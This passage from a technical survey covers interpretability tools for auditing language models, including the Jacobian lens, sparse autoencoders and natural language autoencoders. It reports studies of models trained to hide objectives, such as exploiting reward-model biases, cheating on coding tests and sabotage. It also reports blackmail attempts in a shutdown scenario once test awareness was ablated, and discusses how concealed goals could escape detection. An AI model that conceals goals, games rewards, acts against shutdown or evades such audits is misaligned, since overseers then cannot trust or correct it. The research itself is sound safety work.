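$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{N,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right],$$

where $x_{l,t}$ is the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$, and $x_{N,t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. The readout is then $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l x_l)$.

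In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian is $R$ on every prompt, so the J-lens correctly outputs Paris. When $J_l = I$, the J-lens is the logit lens.

Later positions matter because a model often computes something before using it. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball at "Jordan", several tokens before it names the sport. Basketball is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", so a lens based only on next-token predictions may not show it.

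In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of its depth, they made sense, were more sharply peaked and stayed similar across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they showed the next token instead. These measurements all use the lens, so the early noise could mean either that the early layers hold no readable concepts or that the lens fails to read them.

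In an experiment that did not use the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the residual stream moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the model's depth, the same change in mixture left the stream close to one country until it switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that the model itself changes at about the depth where J-lens readouts begin to make sense, though its early layers may still hold concepts that the lens cannot read.

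The researchers also compared the J-lens vectors, one per vocabulary token, between layers. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have similar patterns of pairwise similarity. The layers formed three groups: roughly the first third, a long middle section and a short final section. Because CKA ignores rotations, a high score between two middle layers means only that concepts are arranged similarly relative to one another in both layers. A steering vector copied from one to the other could still point in the wrong direction.

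### J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream. If J-space were the subspace they span, it would therefore include everything. Gurnee and colleagues instead define it as the set of sparse nonnegative combinations of J-lens vectors:

$$\Big\{\sum_i c_i v_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0, \text{ at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ are nonzero}\Big\},$$

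usually with $k$ no larger than 25. For example, if there were three perpendicular J-lens vectors and $k$ were 1, J-space would consist of three rays. The sum of two points on different rays lies on none of them, so this set is not a subspace, and no fixed projection could remove it from a stream. Researchers have to search for the few J-lens vectors that best reconstruct each individual stream. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, further vectors typically improved the reconstruction no more than random ones did.

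J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the stream's variance, also makes up little of the representation of a single concept. The researchers recorded the stream just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace that item with another. The new item appeared in the model's top five answers on 59% of trials when they used only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, and on 5% when they used only the parts outside J-space, rescaled to the same size.

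*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a direction with a large average effect on the output can have almost any share of the variance, so J-space's small share is not evidence against it. But the replacement test measures the model's output, and the J-lens selects directions by their effect on that output. The test therefore cannot show that the other 93% of the variance is unimportant for decisions the model does not state in its output.

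### Where the J-lens does better

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In all six sets, the J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step factual questions and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. On the multi-step questions, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the matching direction from either of the other lenses. J-lenses fitted on as few as ten prompts beat the other lenses.

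These results are weaker evidence for a change of coordinates than they seem. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that use only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests, so most of the advantage comes from including later positions. When the researchers examined individual readouts, however, they found the single-position version better in earlier layers. The tests would only partly show this, because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer, and many concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens also works.

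J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token were nearly perpendicular in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the depth and approached 1 at the end. The early J-lens vectors lie in a small subspace and their readouts are mostly noise, so the low similarity there does not prove that concepts have turned by 90 degrees. The middle layers are better evidence that a direction's meaning changes with depth, because J-lens readouts make sense there while the logit lens often returns meaningless fragments.

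### The test on GPT-2

An independent test on two older models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, it ranked the token one place higher. In the small model, the logit lens gave the token a median rank between 1 and 43, while the J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers.

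This does not contradict the original results. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which they attribute to what it measures. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Neither model was tested on the task where the J-lens did best, which was finding an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

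The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the tokens one to five positions further on, which is harder to dismiss because the J-lens averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. In the medium model, its disadvantage was larger for tokens further ahead. Poor calibration may explain part of this gap, because a lens can rank tokens sensibly and still give them very low probabilities. Even so, the result is good reason to doubt that the J-lens predicts upcoming words in a small model.

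The first fit used only 30 sequences, but refitting on 150 changed little, and ten sequences were enough for Sonnet 4.5. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. This is consistent with attention sinks distorting the average, because the gradients of many later tokens add up at a sink. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from skipping early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so the size of this problem seems to depend on the model.

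Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix gave it the better score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the altered lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them fillers such as commas. The entries that were kept came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Always ranking common tokens highly can give a good average rank, so researchers should look at the readouts as well as the score.

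### Larger open models

Nanda and two colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts, leaving out the first four tokens of each because of their large norms. The lens detected intermediate concepts on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. On the multilingual prompts, swapping those concepts made the matching answers more likely. Replacing the model's internal representation of an item weakly shifted its report toward the replacement. The layers again formed bands, but the four or five bands overlapped and were less distinct than in Claude.

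The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. If "France" and "Paris" have related directions, swapping one partly swaps the other, so this experiment did not establish that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda accepts the main claims of the original paper but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. A quick trial with four prompts on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model also gave reasonable results, though with few checks.

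In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted J-lenses to 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used CKA to compare the arrangement of 1,456 words between models from different families. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 87% of the depth. Plain output vectors, which the logit lens uses at every layer, scored 0.64, and shuffled word labels scored close to zero. The Jacobian therefore makes models agree more in late layers than their output matrices alone do, an effect that fitting noise would not produce. In the earliest layers it makes them agree less, which is consistent with the poor readouts there.

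They also fitted a rotation between two models' J-lens vectors on one set of words and used it to transfer steering vectors for other words. The rotation kept 92% of the best linear map's steering effect. This is good evidence that J-lens vectors influence output in a wide range of models, but agreement between models does not show that a readout on a particular prompt is complete.

### Dictionaries that cover several layers

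The J-lens relates each layer to the output. Crosscoders instead relate the layers to one another. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers at once and gives each feature one coefficient but a separate direction at every layer:

$$z = \phi\Big(\sum_l W_l\,x_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = \sum_i z_i\, d_{i,l}.$$

The length of $d_{i,l}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present at layer $l$, and the cosine similarity between $d_{i,l}$ and $d_{i,m}$ measures how closely the feature's directions at layers $l$ and $m$ align. In the two-dimensional example, a crosscoder could represent Paris as one feature with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two separate SAEs would learn two features, and comparing their directions would not show that both represent Paris.

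The Anthropic researchers who introduced crosscoders in 2024 found that most features were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it, often gradually. Some features changed direction even across layers where they stayed strong. An auditor who tracks a feature using its direction at one layer could therefore miss it at another layer where the model still represents the concept.

A multi-layer SAE uses one direction per feature for all layers and lets the coefficient change from layer to layer, so it tests how far fixed directions suffice. Lawson and colleagues trained such SAEs in 2024 and expected a feature, once active at a token, to stay active in later layers. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed between tokens. They found a similar result when they corrected the streams with tuned lenses beforehand. A feature that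 becomes inactive may still be in the stream. Its direction may have changed in a way that the correction missed, or larger components may have displaced it from the few features that the SAE can use at once.

In the cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs, each feature has a separate write direction for its own layer $l$ and every later one. The approximate output of the feed-forward block at layer $m$ is

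$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{l \le m}\sum_i z_{i,l}\, d_{i,\,l\to m}.$$

If six layers in a row strengthen the same concept, a transcoder can represent all six with one feature, which simplifies the graph. The spread of that feature's write directions shows how many layers contribute to the concept, not how long a single write persists. The transcoder may also merge steps that the model performs separately.

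All these dictionaries have the same weaknesses as ordinary SAEs, so a researcher should remove a dominant first principal component before measuring how many layers features persist across.

### What an average linear map can miss

The J-lens uses one average Jacobian per layer for every prompt, although the true Jacobian differs between prompts. Suppose a later neuron is active at 1% of positions and, when active, adds 5 to the score of "poison" for each unit of some direction $v$. The neuron contributes only 0.05 to the average, so the lens understates its effect by a factor of 100 wherever it is active. If $v$ raises the score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero.

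Ostrow and colleagues make this precise. For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength of the lens's response is

$$\lVert J_l v\rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final stream, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.1 has a response of only $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The lens therefore responds more strongly to concepts that act the same way almost everywhere, such as the topic of a document, than to information that changes from word to word or depends on a special rule in the prompt.

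In two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences with hidden variables, the formula mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranked those variables. In four open language models, the averaged Jacobian had different singular values from the Jacobians for individual prompts. The experiments did not test whether low consistency makes the lens miss a particular concept in a real language model.

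The average Jacobian can also miss a concept that has a consistent effect. Suppose a later block writes nothing when a coordinate is below 1 and writes "refuse" at full strength when it is above 2, with a steep rise in between. If the coordinate is nearly always either 0 or 3, small changes have no effect and the average Jacobian along it is close to zero. The lens then barely responds to the coordinate, even though the coordinate determines whether the model refuses. Real residual streams have such plateaus, and the abrupt switch between countries in Sonnet 4.5 is another sign of them.

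*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout, with corrections for nonlinearity and for non-Gaussian streams. Massive activations make the non-Gaussian correction hard to ignore. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) instead builds a separate linear map for each input, which reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly, by changing how the gradient passes through the nonlinear steps. The map therefore describes one run, like an attribution graph with frozen scales, and may not predict the effect of an edit.

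The vocabulary is another limit, because a word like "photosynthesis" may appear only as the fragment "phot". Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" alone could stand for photoperiodism or other words. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with one direction per whole word, which found long words about as often as short ones. However, its vocabulary has to be chosen in advance, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

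If an auditor applies the J-lens to every position of a transcript and never finds a word related to deception near the top of the lens's ranking, the model may not be representing deception. It may also be representing deception as a phrase with no single token, in a layer where the lens does not work, or along a direction that matters only in contexts missing from the fitting corpus. For example, a corpus of 1,000 ordinary prompts is likely to lack a sleeper agent's trigger. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised behaviour might bypass J-space, as routine text prediction often does.

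The auditor can rule out some of these explanations. The lens should be fitted on the model under audit, which is why *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted a Gemma lens on the instruction-tuned model instead of using one from the base model. The auditor can then give the model prompts that reliably make it think about deception without naming it, and check how often the lens detects this. Planting a J-lens vector would be too easy a test, because the lens is built to detect such vectors. For a few suspect words, the auditor can also run one backward pass per word to get the direction that promotes that word on the actual prompt, without averaging over other prompts. If the lens detects deception on 80% of the test prompts and none in the transcript, the auditor has some evidence against the kinds of deceptive thought those prompts elicit, but very little against a hidden goal that none of them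 activates.

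## What audits have found with these methods

Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden goal or habit, then asking people or AI agents to find it. Because the researchers already know what is hidden, they can measure how often each method succeeds. Methods that assume a linear residual stream have helped in some of these tests, but prompting the model in unusual ways has often worked as well or better. The most convincing evidence for linear directions comes from experiments in which removing a direction changed the model's behaviour.

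### The reward-model game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned about 52 such biases from invented documents, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of them and to conceal why. Four human teams investigated the model, and three discovered the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so the results don't show how much the SAEs added.

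In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on a new model.

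Agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worry that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way to search those documents. Using an SAE to find the objective assumes that the objective has its own direction and that the SAE's dictionary contains that direction. The comparison shows that a dictionary can lack the objective, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the objective along a fixed direction.

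Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way. Two prompting tricks had revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the new one. An SAE trained on the unmodified Llama, without the invented documents, gave a better clue. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or by adding needless decimals. But in the unmodified Llama, this feature was active mainly on technical texts, including chemistry and machine learning, so its usual label would not have suggested a link to reward models. The researchers ran no audit game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor. They also recorded only when the feature was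 active and did not test whether removing it would stop the behaviour.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to compare tools on more than one hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, and for half of each group they used a stricter version of this training that penalized confessions directly.

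An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
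| Dictating the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens added little for any type of model. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five tools that use model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

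The SAE did help in one case, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the prompting tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

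Some of these failures don't count against the linear assumption. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering is a clearer problem for the assumption because it often made models claim misalignment they did not have, so adding the vector evidently did more than make the answers honest.

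The logit lens's poor result is only weak evidence about the J-lens, which AuditBench did not include. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 50 of 80 without correcting for changes in direction. They kept only positions where its output differed strongly from the model's final prediction. Such a difference can arise because the stream contains an unspoken concept, or because the lens doesn't work at that layer.

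The agent's SAE and lens readouts also came from 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no tool that used the model's internals helped to find it. The behaviour may never have been active on those prompts. Having the model generate user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs under the milder concealment training, because it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

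Prompting also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 audit game in which teams that could only query the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning better than prompting did. But narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

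### SAEs and linear probes

An auditor who already knows which property to look for can train a linear probe instead of an SAE. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well the two methods detect harmful intent in prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, ordinary linear probes worked better than probes that used a few SAE features, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Linear probes also rely on linear directions, so the result isn't evidence against such directions. It suggests that the SAE lost part of a signal that was linearly readable in the stream.

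SAEs also produce an unwieldy amount of output, because each token has its own list of active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the residual stream averaged over a whole conversation turn. A language model rated this SAE's features as a better description of the turn than an ordinary SAE's features 77% of the time. But they identified the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's features.

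Averaging works only if the important content is preserved when the residual streams of many tokens are added together. Because the experiment used a Qwen-2.5-7B model, massive activations could make some features track turn length unless researchers exclude the tokens with those activations.

### Removing signs of test awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the executive. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

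The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words of the latter kind at every position in the middle layers. They ran each of six prompts 30 times. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

This experiment assumes that the model represents its recognition of the test along the same directions at every position in a layer, and that removing those directions leaves other computations unchanged. The change in behaviour supports the first assumption. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the experiment compared the ablated model with the original model, not with one missing 28 unrelated directions. The direction for "fake" may also be used in other judgements. Later blocks can partly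 compensate for an ablation, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail if it believed the scenario was real.

A different intervention had a similar effect on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card (a developer's report on a model and its safety tests), Anthropic reports that suppressing representations of test awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, in particular cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the suspicion could also protect against misuse outside tests.

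Gurnee and colleagues included a better control in an experiment on honesty. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it and asked for them. They then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, without asking for reflections. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so in this test the removal did not make both models less honest. On a second benchmark, the removal raised both scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 in the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 in the original, so part of the effect there was not specific to the training.

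### Readouts without an intervention

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. They compared each with a baseline but did not remove the directions they found.

The first model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" often appeared among the lens's top ten at the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, but almost never in the baseline. These words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so they may reflect the content of those documents as much as a disposition to cheat.

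The other was the model from the reward-model game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was a simple arithmetic question, and never in the baseline. Neither word appeared with the logit lens in the same model at the same positions. This is good evidence that correcting for depth can matter in an audit. However, the researchers knew which two words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

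### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports using activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in the alignment assessment. In one investigation, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an attribution graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. The graph supports this explanation of the run but doesn't predict what an intervention would do.

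*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to identify the causally important features, which assumes that the effect of a small change indicates the effect of a large one. Gradient rankings can also differ between SAEs, as they did in Gemma-2-9B.

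Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognizes these actions as transgressive while taking them. An auditor reading only the output could mistake such an action for an innocent error.

Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audits as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotage models were not trained in concealment, so the result is little evidence of whether the audits would catch models that hide their goals.

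### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of splitting it into directions. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Both first learn from summaries written by another model. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write text from which the reconstructor can recover $h$, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the error

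$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length one, so an NLA's output cannot contain information about the residual stream's norm. Their NLAs reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance.

An NLA needs no fixed dictionary, and unlike a list of words or features, it can express how concepts relate to one another. It might also read information that the model stores nonlinearly, though the researchers mention this only as a possibility.

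Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the reward-model game, training both the NLA and an SAE on generic data without the invented documents. Agents without access to the target's training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting reward models. Agents that could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without the NLA and gained nothing from it.

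An NLA's statements are harder to trace to their source than the output of a probe or a lens. A probe or a lens applies a fixed calculation to the activation, while an NLA's verbalizer is a language model that can produce plausible text that the activation doesn't support. In the game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. Its mentions of reward-model biases may have come from that information as well as from the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but the auditor can't conclude that the target was representing the objective at that token. Applying the same verbalizer to activations from a model without the objective would help separate the two explanations.

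NLAs also invent details. On a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation included a made-up quote about a white jacket. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and general themes are more reliable than specific details. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to be used to verify individual claims.

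Interventions provide a stronger check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the stream. The model then changed its planned rhyme about half the time. In another test, the user asked for odd numbers, but the prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made the model choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The explanations need no fixed directions, but this check still relies on linearity because it adds a vector to the stream.

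Evidence from outside the model confirmed one finding. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

NLAs also found signs of unspoken test awareness on 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. There is no ground truth to check these rates against, but they moved in the expected direction when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues built a J-lens score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation". The score separated positions the NLA had flagged from other positions with an AUC of 0.853, so much of this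 signal seems to be linearly readable.

The J-lens also uses far less compute, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. In a comparison on 18 claims about six transcripts, an agent with the J-lens did about as well as an agent with an NLA on four transcripts and worse on the other two. The comparison favoured the NLA, because the correct answers came from the NLA study.

### When an audit finds nothing

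The distortions in the residual stream can easily hide a signal, but they are much less likely to explain why removing words about testing makes a model attempt blackmail. A null result is therefore less reliable than a positive finding that researchers have confirmed by intervention.

The choice of layer alone can produce a null result. In the reward-model game, the hidden objective appeared in the output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the model, but the output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through included individual biases without the objective behind them.

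A behaviour can also bypass the representations that a method reads. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space. Claude then named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A harmful habit could also be automatic enough to bypass the J-space.

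How much a null result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method would have found the problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. With a tool that good and no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the probability only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.778}{0.1 \times 0.778 + 0.9} \approx 8\% .$$

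The best prompting tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models. At that rate, the probability would fall to about 1.5%. An auditor rarely knows which of these groups a new model resembles.
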